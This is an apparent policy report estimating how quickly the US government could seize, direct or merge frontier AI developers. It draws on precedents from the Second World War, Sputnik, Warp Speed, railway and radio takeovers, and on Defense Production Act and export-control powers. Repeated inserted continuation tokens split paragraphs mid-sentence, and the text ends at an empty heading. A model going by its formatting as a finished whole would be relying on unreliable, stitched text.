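The conversion of American industry looks like the fastest of the four cases if measured from the attack on Pearl Harbor. Officials froze car sales on 1 January 1942, and on 16 January Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industrial output, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, ordered carmakers to stop making civilian vehicles after 2 February, 57 days after the attack. The ban was due to start on 15 January, but the government delayed it by 18 days after more than 400 car dealers lobbied a House committee, as Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) reports.

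Converting car plants to war production was harder than stopping car production. Tanks and military trucks had little in common with family cars, and retooling a plant stopped its output for months, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. War production as a whole peaked in late 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor.

It would probably have taken longer without the preparations of 1940 and 1941. British and French orders had already enlarged the aircraft industry. In June 1940 Congress let a federal lending agency finance new arms plants. A month later, a Senate committee voted 11 to 10 for a tax rule that let companies write off such plants over five years. The historian Alan Gropman contrasts this with Germany, which got more weapons out of its existing factories. The Americans spent money and materials on building factories first, so much of the capacity was finished or under construction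 when the United States entered the war. In March 1941 the government also began to give defence orders priority for aluminium, and it later did the same for steel, copper and rubber.

The decision lag was about 20 months if the trigger was the German attack on France in May 1940. Roosevelt called that year for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told his advisory commission which kinds to build. The commission had no chairman and no power to make decisions. Its successor, the Office of Production Management, had two heads and could still only advise the president on priorities.

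Carmakers were selling well to civilians and saw little reason to stop for a war that might not come. Alfred Sloan of General Motors worried about the cost of converting his plants to war production and back. When the price controller Leon Henderson ordered cuts in car production in July 1941, the businessmen in the production office objected. Roosevelt settled the dispute by moving responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson's office to theirs.

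Arguments about authority continued after Pearl Harbor. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the wartime economy, says nearly four years passed between the first planning board in August 1939 and the final supervising agency in May 1943, and judges that output could have been higher. Even so, American factories built 96,000 aircraft in 1944, nearly twice the number that had seemed out of reach in 1940.

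The government took control of the car industry's output without taking its shares. General Motors and Ford stayed separate, privately owned companies, but they no longer decided what to make. A similar order telling AI companies to stop training commercial models and use their chips for a defence model would leave them privately owned but no longer independent. The government would gain control as soon as they obeyed, though a useful defence model might be many months away.

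### Sputnik and the new agencies

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a Chinese developer suddenly releasing the world's best model, because a rival showed a jump in capability and no deaths or war followed. Anyone with a radio could detect the satellite, and its launch suggested that Soviet rockets could soon carry warheads to American cities.

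The US government's first new institution after Sputnik was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the defence secretary established four months after the launch, on 7 February 1958, to run military space projects. A civilian space agency needed a law and took longer. President Eisenhower sent Congress a bill on 2 April and signed it on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October, three days short of a year after Sputnik. It had about 8,000 staff from the start because it absorbed an existing federal aeronautics body with its own laboratories.

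Neither agency produced the first American satellite. Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958, a week before ARPA existed. Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team already had a suitable launcher, but the administration had chosen a Navy rocket, which exploded on the pad in December during its first attempt to launch a satellite. Letting the Army team try as well was the quickest response to Sputnik, taking less than three months from permission to orbit.

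NASA's early history also includes a slow merger. NASA wanted von Braun's engineers, but the Army didn't want to lose them. They transferred in July 1960, 21 months after NASA opened, even though they already worked for the federal government and there were no shareholders to object. The Air Force kept its own space programme, and private contractors continued to build most of the rockets.

The new agencies didn't bring a quick lead either. The Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961, and President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon only after that. Apollo cost $177 billion in 2023 dollars and reached the Moon eight years after his decision. The response to Sputnik was fast if measured by the founding of NASA, but the United States took most of the 1960s to overtake the Soviet Union.

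ARPA lost most of its space work within two years and turned to speculative research. Much later, as DARPA, it helped show that scientists could quickly develop vaccines made from genetic material after an outbreak. The covid vaccines of 2020 drew on that work.

### Paying companies to hurry

Chinese scientists published the covid virus's genome on 10 January 2020. American officials and the biotech company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within three days, and the first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. There was no emergency vaccine programme at that point.

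The idea for one emergency programme came partly from a telephone call that Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, later described at Penn LDI, a health economics institute in Philadelphia. At the end of March his department was about to invest roughly half a billion dollars in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Azar asked when the vaccine would arrive, how many doses the money would buy and at what price, and learned that the deal covered none of this. Azar, who had run the American business of the drug company Eli Lilly, concluded that drug companies left to their own timetable would "take forever". Drug companies normally test a little, wait for the result, and only then pay for the next step or for a large factory.

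Azar told his staff to assume that only science would limit them, not money, since Congress had just spent $2 trillion on pandemic relief. He also brought in the Defense Department for logistics. News of the plan came out at the end of April, when *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) called it a "Manhattan Project-style effort". The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. Six days later it signed a $1.2 billion deal with AstraZeneca, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Operation Warp Speed*. It had made deals with Johnson & Johnson and Moderna before the programme began.

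The takeover lag was short because the government had nothing to take over. Officials backed six vaccines, two on each of three technologies, and paid to set up late-stage trials while early-stage ones were still running. Companies began commercial-scale manufacturing in June, before anyone knew which vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money and throw the doses away. The government also used the Defense Production Act to give 18 of the companies' supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

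Each company kept its own vaccine and had its own contract. A table from the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $1 billion to Johnson & Johnson, $1.6 billion to Novavax and just over $2 billion to Sanofi and GSK, each for 100 million doses. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains that Pfizer would get about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine.

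The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, seven months after the launch. Mass supply was slower. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first due by January 2021, but GAO found the companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Factories were scarce, and some supplies that used to arrive within a week took up to three months.

Sceptics think the programme gets too much credit. Mother Jones' *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) points out that more than two dozen companies had announced vaccine projects by mid-February. Lincicome and Zhu of the free-market Cato Institute, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Was Vaccine Development an Example of Successful Industrial Policy* (2021), argue that the first vaccine to market disproves the claim that government planning triumphed, because it came from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. They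 are right about the invention, which owed more to the previous decade of research, much of it publicly funded, than to anything officials did in May. But designing a vaccine took days. The government's money, and its willingness to waste some of it, helped most with the trials and factories, which normally took years.

Keeping the companies separate also helped. By the end of January 2021, Sanofi and GSK's vaccine, which used the most established of the three technologies, hadn't started its final trials. If officials had merged the six efforts and relied on that technology, they might have had no vaccine that winter.

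The designers of Warp Speed modelled it on the Manhattan Project, as one of them, Robert Kadlec, confirmed to D'Souza and colleagues. Like the Manhattan Project, Warp Speed pursued several approaches at once, had a large budget, built factories early, and paired a scientist with a general, but it did not include state ownership. So when an American official calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, the resulting programme could easily be a set of contracts with five companies that remain competitors.

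### Why some lags were short

Officials acted within weeks when harm had already happened, but took years to act on experts' predictions. The response to a Chinese AI breakthrough would probably fall somewhere in between, as the response to Sputnik did. It could be slower than the Sputnik response, because anyone could hear the satellite's radio signal, whereas officials might spend months arguing over whether a new model was as good as its makers said. The response to a cyberattack that killed many people would be closer in speed to the one after Pearl Harbor.

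How long a takeover took depended mostly on what the people already in charge stood to lose. Vaccine companies were offered money and signed within days. Carmakers gave up their main business but got defence contracts in exchange, and with the country at war they had little choice. The Army stood to lose its best rocket engineers and got nothing comparable in return, so it held on to them for 21 months. Merging the frontier AI developers would resemble the Army's case, except that the developers would also have shareholders and lawyers who could resist the merger.

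Unclear authority added to the delay. Groves could commit money and choose sites, and the heads of Warp Speed could make most decisions without seeking permission. William Knudsen, the General Motors president whom Roosevelt put in charge of industrial production in 1940, was at least as experienced as any of them but achieved much less because he could only advise. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers preferred the programme's central leadership to the usual division of responsibility among agencies. If a president announced an AI project without giving its director power over chips and staff, it could face delays like those of 1941.

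Programmes produced output quickly when most of the work was already done. Explorer 1 had a rocket ready, Moderna had been working with government scientists for about a decade, and the arms plants of 1942 had a head start of up to 18 months. The Manhattan Project had to design its factories from scratch, which is the main reason its output lag was five times as long as Warp Speed's. An AI project would start in a strong position in this respect, because the data centres exist and the researchers know how to train frontier models. It would lose much of that advantage if the researchers left.

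### What the Manhattan analogy gets wrong

The Manhattan Project created an atomic industry where there had been none. In 1940 the field consisted of a few university groups, and the government soon became their main source of money, so it never had to buy out a company that was already building bombs. An AI project would have to reduce the number of frontier developers from five to one. SCSP similarly says that, in American science generally, industry now holds the tools that government used to pay for.

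Money also gave the government more leverage during the Manhattan Project. Adjusted for inflation, the whole project cost less than half of what American technology companies now spend on AI in a year. A government could still outspend these companies, but it would compete with them for the same chips and researchers, so much of its money might only raise chip prices and researchers' pay.

Secrecy is the other big difference. Bush stopped the publication of uranium research in 1940, and many of the project's workers first learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling thinks secrecy was a great advantage because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

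A government couldn't merge OpenAI and Anthropic in secret. Their customers, investors and staff would know within hours, and so would the Chinese government, which might respond with its own emergency programme. Congress and the courts would have time to intervene before the takeover was complete. The merged project could hide what it was training, but people would already be arguing publicly about whether it should exist.

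Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But a president launches nuclear weapons directly, whereas a developer releases a model that other people may then misuse. So even after a successful test, a state project that built a powerful model would still have to decide who could use it.

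Building a bomb also gave the project a natural end. Groves's electromagnetic plant began shutting down in September 1945, the month Japan formally surrendered. D'Souza and colleagues argue that crash programmes suit concrete technical goals with a deadline and are hard to sustain once the emergency passes. Warp Speed's scientific head left in February 2021, and the programme soon slowed to normal bureaucratic speed. Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* warns that such a programme wouldn't be worth its cost for most problems. An AI project ordered to stay ahead of China would have to keep its researchers working at emergency pace for as long as China kept trying to catch up.

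## How fast governments took over private companies

The emergency programmes mostly paid companies to do new work. The US government has also taken control of work that companies were already doing, in industries including railways and mortgages. The table gives the timing of five takeovers and one merger. Legal control means the government has the right to give orders. Joint operation means the separate companies or sites have started working as one system.

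| Case | Trigger to decision | Decision to legal control | Decision to joint operation | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, 1917 | Same day, from the declaration of war | 1 day | 15 months | March 1920 |
| RCA merger, 1919 | A few weeks, from news of a sale to the British | None taken | 7½ months | RCA was private throughout |
| Railways, 1917 | Almost 9 months, from entry into the war | 2 days | 6 weeks, to a national organisation | March 1920 |
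| Steel mills, 1952 | 4 days, from the strike notice | Hours | Not attempted | June 1952 |
| Airport screening, 2001 | 10 weeks, from the 11 September attacks | 3 months | 12 months | Continues |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | 8 weeks, from the collapse in their shares | Same day | Nearly 11 years, to a shared product | Still in force in late 2025 |

In four of the five takeovers, the government could give orders within two days of deciding to take over. Joint operation took much longer whenever anyone tried it. The takeover lag is between these two times.

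### The Navy takes over radio

Radio was a young industry in 1917, 16 years after the first transatlantic signal. The largest American operator was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company. Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, had wanted the government to own radio since before the war, and in December 1916 he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter dated 30 March 1917 that he never sent, he called radio "a natural Government monopoly" because uncoordinated stations drown out each other's signals.

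Congress declared war on 6 April 1917. President Wilson signed the order to take over radio stations the same day, using a 1912 radio law (Office of the Historian, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917). The Navy had control of the stations on 7 April, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). It took over 59 commercial stations and closed those it didn't need. The decision was so quick because Congress had already authorized wartime seizure and the Navy already knew what it wanted.

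The Navy left most of the engineering to the companies. According to the U.S. Navy's *Radio Telegraphy*, officials thought using existing firms and their engineers would be better than starting a large new company in wartime. The Navy didn't centralise control of the transatlantic stations in Washington until July 1918, 15 months after the seizure. Storms had wrecked most of the stations' antennas the previous winter, and one station in New Jersey carried most of the traffic for months.

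Patents caused more trouble than the stations did. In September 1916 a court ruled that American Marconi and the inventor Lee de Forest were infringing each other's patents. As a result, neither could legally make the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, unless the other agreed. Manufacturers made tubes for the Navy anyway, believing that patent owners could sue only the government. On 4 March 1918 the Supreme Court decided that the manufacturers were liable, and they threatened to stop production.

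The government fixed this in 25 days. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, wrote to de Forest's company accepting responsibility for patent claims, and in July Congress made suing the government the patent owners' only remedy. Any company could now use any other company's inventions for war work, and the government would pay for them later. Working out how much it owed took until May 1921. Howeth reports that seven firms claimed almost $14.9 million in total, and a government board recommended less than $2.9 million for all the claimants. American Marconi first listed 350 patents that it thought the government had infringed, then cut the list to four.

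A government could try the same thing with AI developers, ordering them to share their models and training methods and promising to compensate them later. That might take weeks, whereas a merger would take months. But patents are published, and any competent manufacturer can follow them. Much of what a frontier developer knows is in private code and its researchers' heads, so an order to share would transfer less of it.

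### From the Navy to RCA

Daniels tried to make the Navy's emergency control permanent. During the war the Navy had bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents for $1.6 million, and then American Marconi's coastal stations. When he asked Congress in December 1918 to let the Navy keep its monopoly, a congressman accused him of spending public money on a purchase the committee had refused to approve. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on 16 January 1919, even though the government by then owned most of the coastal stations and had run the whole system for 21 months.

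Naval officers then looked for a private American company to do the job. They were in a hurry because British Marconi had offered more than $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, General Electric's powerful new long-distance transmitters, and wanted exclusive use of the technology. Britain already dominated undersea cables. On 7 April 1919, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's officials in New York. Hooper later described the meeting in Radio Broadcast.

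The officers asked General Electric not to sell. Bullard appealed to the directors' patriotism and told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson was personally concerned. The directors dropped the sale. Howeth found no record of Bullard's instructions, and Wilson's role came under scrutiny only in 1929, when both Wilson and Bullard were dead. Informal control of AI developers could begin with similar polite visits from officials.

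General Electric had spent over $1 million on a machine with no buyer, so the Navy suggested that it start an international radio company. By 30 May the two sides had drafted an agreement in which the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly. When Daniels came back from Europe, he wouldn't sign until he had consulted the cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without him: it bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi on 5 September, incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October, and moved American Marconi's business into it on 20 November. The British sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American radio, although it had not done so.

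American Marconi's staff all moved to RCA, and the only difference they noticed was "a different company name on the pay check". The other large patent holders took longer. The telephone company AT&T agreed to share patents and bought RCA stock in July 1920, and Westinghouse joined in June 1921, almost 27 months after the New York meeting.

This is the closest American precedent for a state merging a young technology industry, and the state did it without seizing anything. Howeth was a retired naval captain writing the Navy's official history, so he may give the officers too much credit. The companies also had their own strong reason to combine, because the government's protection against patent suits ended with the war and no company owned enough patents to build a complete radio set legally. Frontier AI developers can each train a leading model without the others' permission, so officials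 would need stronger incentives or threats to merge them.

The Navy had helped create RCA but didn't control it. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative, but the former Marconi managers who ran the company refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival operators. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that several people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. RCA's founders had planned for long-distance telegraphy, but the next big market was broadcasting. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, many of them from new companies that RCA tried unsuccessfully to stop with lawsuits. A merged AI project could similarly lose its lead if someone outside it found a better way to train models.

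### Running the railways as one system

The railways were much bigger than radio, with 2,905 companies and 1.7 million employees in 1916. In August of that year Wilson gained the legal power to take them over in wartime, but he didn't use it until almost nine months after the US entered the war.

The railroad companies first tried to fix the problem themselves by forming a Railroads' War Board in April 1917 to coordinate their traffic. Financial History reports that more than 145,000 loaded freight cars had been stuck in eastern terminals in February, and that the board cut the number at the East Coast ports to 60,000 by July, but that it was above 180,000 by early November. Ships for Europe were waiting for coal. Measured from early November, the decision lag was about seven weeks. Voluntary cooperation that partly works can delay a takeover for a long time, and a promising agreement among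 AI developers might do the same.

President Wilson signed the proclamation taking over the railroads on 26 December 1917, and it took effect at noon two days later (Wilson 1917). He put William McAdoo, the treasury secretary and his son-in-law, in charge. Almost nothing else changed that day, because Wilson directed the railroads' boards, officers and employees to carry on as usual, in their companies' names, until McAdoo ordered otherwise. Wilson also promised owners roughly their average operating income of the previous three years, which gave them little reason to fight the takeover.

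The railroads were still congested about three weeks after the government took legal control, and its fuel administrator ordered factories east of the Mississippi to close temporarily to save coal and relieve the congestion. McAdoo announced his organisation on 9 February 1918, and Congress passed the law on compensation and funding on 21 March, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. McAdoo wrote that all his plans were tentative until the money arrived.

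After that he moved fast. In *Report to the President*, McAdoo (1918) described the first seven months. He had taken the railway presidents off operations and put seven regional directors in charge. Most of the country's track was now run by managers who had to give up their company posts, and trains no longer competed for passengers between the same cities. The backlog of 180,000 cars was gone. McAdoo was assessing his own work, and the end of an unusually severe winter must have helped. He also claimed to have cut 400 senior officers, but his table, which includes the new regional and Washington staff, implies a cut of 264. Even so, six to eight months from seizure to a working national system is quick for an industry of that size.

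Higher pay helped to keep the railway workforce. McAdoo gave the lowest-paid workers rises of up to 43% and introduced a basic eight-hour day, but he cut the highest salary from $100,000 to $50,000. An executive who disliked this could hardly join a competitor, because the government was running the competitors too. The AI researchers a project would most need to keep are also among the best paid, but they could start a company, move abroad or stop working.

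Congress had promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The companies got them back on 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the fighting stopped. This was possible because the companies' owners, debts and track had stayed legally separate. Merged AI developers would be harder to separate, because researchers would still know the training methods they had learned from their former rivals.

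### Eight weeks in the steel mills

In 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers and steel companies couldn't agree on wages. The union postponed a strike several times at President Truman's request, then gave notice on 4 April that it would strike on the 9th. On the evening of 8 April, a few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

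Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills, now as managers for the government. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's house that same night. On 29 April a district judge ruled against the seizure, and workers began to walk out. An appeals court suspended the ruling the next day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them at once. The union then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

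The government held the steel industry for 55 days but directed very little of it. Sawyer had meant to raise wages, but on 3 May the Supreme Court barred him from changing the terms of employment while it considered the case. In practice, the managers kept working for the companies. The seizure kept the mills running for eight weeks, but if Truman had wanted to merge them, he would barely have started in that time.

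AI developers would probably go to court as quickly as the steel companies did, and their staff might avoid committing themselves until they knew who would win. A steel company that gets its mill back has everything it had before, but a developer would not if the government had copied its weights. Eight weeks of disputed control would be far more than enough time to copy them, and a judge could order officials to delete the copies but couldn't easily check that they had deleted all of them.

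### Replacing the airport screeners

Before September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired private contractors to do it. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) treats the federal takeover of this work as a clear case of nationalization for security reasons, though few people describe it that way.

Almost everyone in Congress wanted stricter airport screening after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but passing a law still took ten weeks because the House and Senate disagreed about who should employ the screeners. The Senate voted 100 to 0 on 11 October 2001 to make them federal employees. The House preferred to let the president choose between federal staff and supervised contractors. They compromised in mid-November, and President Bush signed the law on 19 November. An argument over who should employ the staff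 of AI developers would be much more heated.

The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the airlines' screening duties in February 2002 and kept the contractors working while it hired its own screeners. The law gave the agency until 19 November 2002 to put federal screeners in place, and it met the deadline with more than 40,000 at over 400 airports. Five airports kept private screeners as a test. Because of the rush, the TSA's main recruiting contract grew from about $104 million to $741 million, and in 2003 the agency had to dismiss more than 1,200 screeners after late background checks.

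This is the only one of the five cases in which the government replaced most of the workforce. Many of the old screeners weren't eligible for the new jobs because the law required US citizenship. The TSA could manage without them because it could train a new screener in weeks, and annual turnover under the contractors had already been above 100% at many large airports. A state AI project that excluded foreign researchers would lose people it could not replace in a year, and perhaps not at all. Vetting everyone first would lengthen the takeover lag, but vetting them afterwards would risk repeating the TSA's mistake with far more dangerous secrets.

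### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of all American home loans. Their shares collapsed in July as house prices fell, and Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, asked Congress for the power to rescue them. He told senators that he would be less likely to need the power if everyone knew he had it. President Bush signed a law granting it on 30 July. The government took over both companies 38 days later, on 6 September.

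The government used a conservatorship, in which a regulator runs a troubled company in place of its directors and shareholders. The regulator replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares. Both boards agreed within a weekend, because the companies needed the money and the new law protected directors from shareholders' lawsuits if they consented. Most of the staff stayed, and the regulator let the companies offer about $210 million in bonuses to keep them.

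Both companies lost their independence that weekend but kept operating separately, with their own staff and computer systems. The regulator later told them to build a shared system for issuing mortgage securities. They set up a joint company for it in 2013 and issued the first common security in June 2019. There was no emergency by then, so this shows how slowly a merger can go without urgency, and a wartime project would surely be faster. The conservatorships, which officials had presented as temporary, were still in force 17 years after they began.

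The government could also take over a bankrupt AI developer, of the kind Schneier and Sanders imagine, in a weekend if Congress had already given it the power. But it would need people who already understood how the developer trains its models, just as the mortgage regulator had examiners who already knew both companies' finances.

### Weights, chips and staff

An AI company's value lies mostly in its model weights, computing power and staff, and a government would get hold of them at very different speeds.

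The model weights would be the fastest part to take over because they are files, and officials could have a copy within a day or so if the company cooperated. A copy would be enough for a government that wanted to use an existing model for intelligence work or stop the company from releasing it. But the copy would be much less useful by the following year unless someone kept training better models.

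Computing power would be harder to take over, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that seized only the developer would get its rental contracts but not the chips. The TSA is a better comparison than radio stations and railways, which came with their equipment, because it started with contractors that others had hired and airport buildings that others owned. Stopping a training run on rented chips could take a day, since the company that owns them can switch them off. Combining several developers' chips would take much longer, because the clusters are in different places and use different kinds of chip, and engineers would have to adapt each developer's software. Google would be a further complication, because it rents out chips and is also a frontier developer that the government might want to merge.

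Staff would probably determine how fast a takeover could go. Suppose 200 people understand a developer's newest training run and 60 of them resign in the first month. The government would still have the weights and the chips, but it might have to pause the run while the remaining staff work out what their colleagues had been doing. The railways, RCA and the mortgage companies avoided this problem by leaving most people in the same jobs, often under the same managers, an approach that keeps the work going but delays the merger.

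A government that only wanted to halt or inspect a developer's work might therefore need just days, if the necessary laws were already in place and data centre operators complied. For a merged project, RCA's seven and a half months and the TSA's twelve are better guides, but both had advantages that an AI project would lack. RCA's partners wanted to combine, and the TSA could hire almost anyone. Six months to a year seems a reasonable guess for a merged AI project if most researchers were willing to stay, but it could take much longer if they weren't.

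## What US law allows and how quickly

The president has no general power to nationalise an AI company or order two to merge, but several older laws give him strong control over particular things a developer needs, such as chips, customers and foreign staff. Congress wrote these laws for wartime factories, foreign trade and patents, so lawyers have to argue by analogy about how they apply to AI, and a company that disagrees with the government's interpretation can sue.

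### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA gives the president two compulsory powers. He can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence.

A priority order takes days or weeks and leaves the number of developers unchanged. Commerce Department rules normally give a supplier up to three weeks to accept or refuse one, and less in an emergency. If the Pentagon wanted priority access to a model that a developer already sells, the company would have few grounds for refusing. But a supplier may turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer could cite that rule to withhold an internal model, although the Commerce Department could change the rule.

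The Defense Production Act's allocation power could reduce the number of frontier developers if officials used it to assign most of the country's AI chips to one project. The Act covers facilities and services, which seems broad enough to include data centres and chip rental. To control the civilian market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president could easily write that finding for AI chips. A judge would more likely question whether Congress meant in 1950 to let a president close most of an industry by taking away its inputs. The Supreme Court has recently demanded clear authorisation for measures of that size.

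The DPA also lets the government lend, subsidise and buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon used this part of the law to buy $400 million of preferred shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, even though the act doesn't mention buying shares. The government could use the same power to buy a stake in a willing AI developer, but not to force a sale. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

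The 1950 act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A narrower seizure power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948. If a company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and pay fair compensation. Lawyers would argue over whether a model counts as goods, and a developer could avoid the question by accepting the order.

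Most of the DPA is temporary. Its compulsory powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended them to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. On 30 November, Congress had only a handful of working days left to pass another extension (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so a long gap is unlikely. But the act lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, and for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new priority contracts but can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A developer that already had a priority contract would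 therefore be more exposed during a lapse than one that had always refused to sign one.

A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would renew the act until 2031. It would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and keep government shareholdings under the act below 15%. The emergency condition would probably delay a president by only a few hours, because presidents declare national emergencies often and dozens are in force.

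### Pooling companies by agreement

Rival developers that combined their chips and researchers would normally risk an antitrust suit. The DPA gives them a defence if they do it under a "voluntary agreement" that the president has initiated. The act's section on voluntary agreements requires these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
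2. The official in charge consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies.
3. Officials give seven days' public notice of each meeting to draft the agreement, and both antitrust agencies take part.
4. The attorney general finds in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do, and the official in charge sends the agreement to Congress.

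Trump made the first finding, in almost exactly those words, in a memorandum about munitions and supply chains on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He would probably need a new finding for AI. Officials could then hold the first meeting within about three weeks if they used existing rules. They were slower in the pandemic. The first draft agreement came on 19 May 2020, 53 days after the president's order of 27 March, and still needed the attorney general's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

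When something has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the president can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the notices afterwards. A cyberattack on the power grid would therefore give the president a faster legal route to pooling than a Chinese breakthrough would.

Five companies could use such an agreement to run one joint training project and stop their own. They would keep their separate owners and products, leaving one frontier developer instead of five. All five would have to agree to this, any of them could later leave, and the attorney general could end the agreement at any time. Until 1975 the president could grant companies blanket immunity, but now a company has to prove in court that it followed the agreement. This defence probably doesn't cover suits under state consumer protection laws.

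Voluntary agreements don't expire with the rest of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If Congress didn't reauthorize the act by 11 December, the president would lose the power to give developers orders but could still invite them to combine.

### The Nvidia discussions

In November 2026 the Washington Post, citing three sources, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had considered threatening the board of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, with the DPA. The administration wanted Jensen Huang back as chief executive after he resigned on 12 November over an affair, but the act doesn't cover reinstating an executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

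The DPA doesn't let a president make personnel changes at a private company, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* pointed out. The one administration official the Post quoted on the law's use didn't claim otherwise, but said the government could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would cut its profits. If the report is right, officials considered threatening Nvidia with a lawful production order to get Huang reinstated, which they couldn't lawfully order.

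Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Trump said he had "convinced" the board, and Vice President JD Vance had held private talks with Huang, so the DPA may not have made the difference. The episode shows that the White House could influence who ran a company as important as Nvidia without issuing an order, and could do so in under two weeks. A similar threat might persuade a developer's board to accept a merger that the government could not impose under any statute.

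### A letter to one company

Export controls are faster than anything in the DPA. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a single company a letter, known to lawyers as an "is informed" letter, saying that it now needs a licence to supply a particular product to particular customers. The letter requires no hearing or public notice and can take effect on the day it arrives. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling its best AI chips to China. After another in April 2025, it lost $4.5 billion on chips made for the Chinese market.

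The power also applies inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. This rule is probably the basis for the June 2026 order on Fable 5, which covered even Anthropic's foreign-national staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a single frontier model.

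Such a letter could cause a developer to fall behind the frontier without giving the government control of its weights, chips or staff. If a third of a company's researchers were foreign nationals and a letter barred them from its newest model, the company would immediately lose a third of its research team. If the ban lasted a year, the company would probably fall behind.

A company might challenge the letter by arguing that it has exported nothing. The Commerce Department has said since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export, and someone who chats with a model on its developer's servers never receives the model. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, and the company's product would be switched off while it argued its case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has promised to use export controls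 and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

### Emergency economic powers and secrecy

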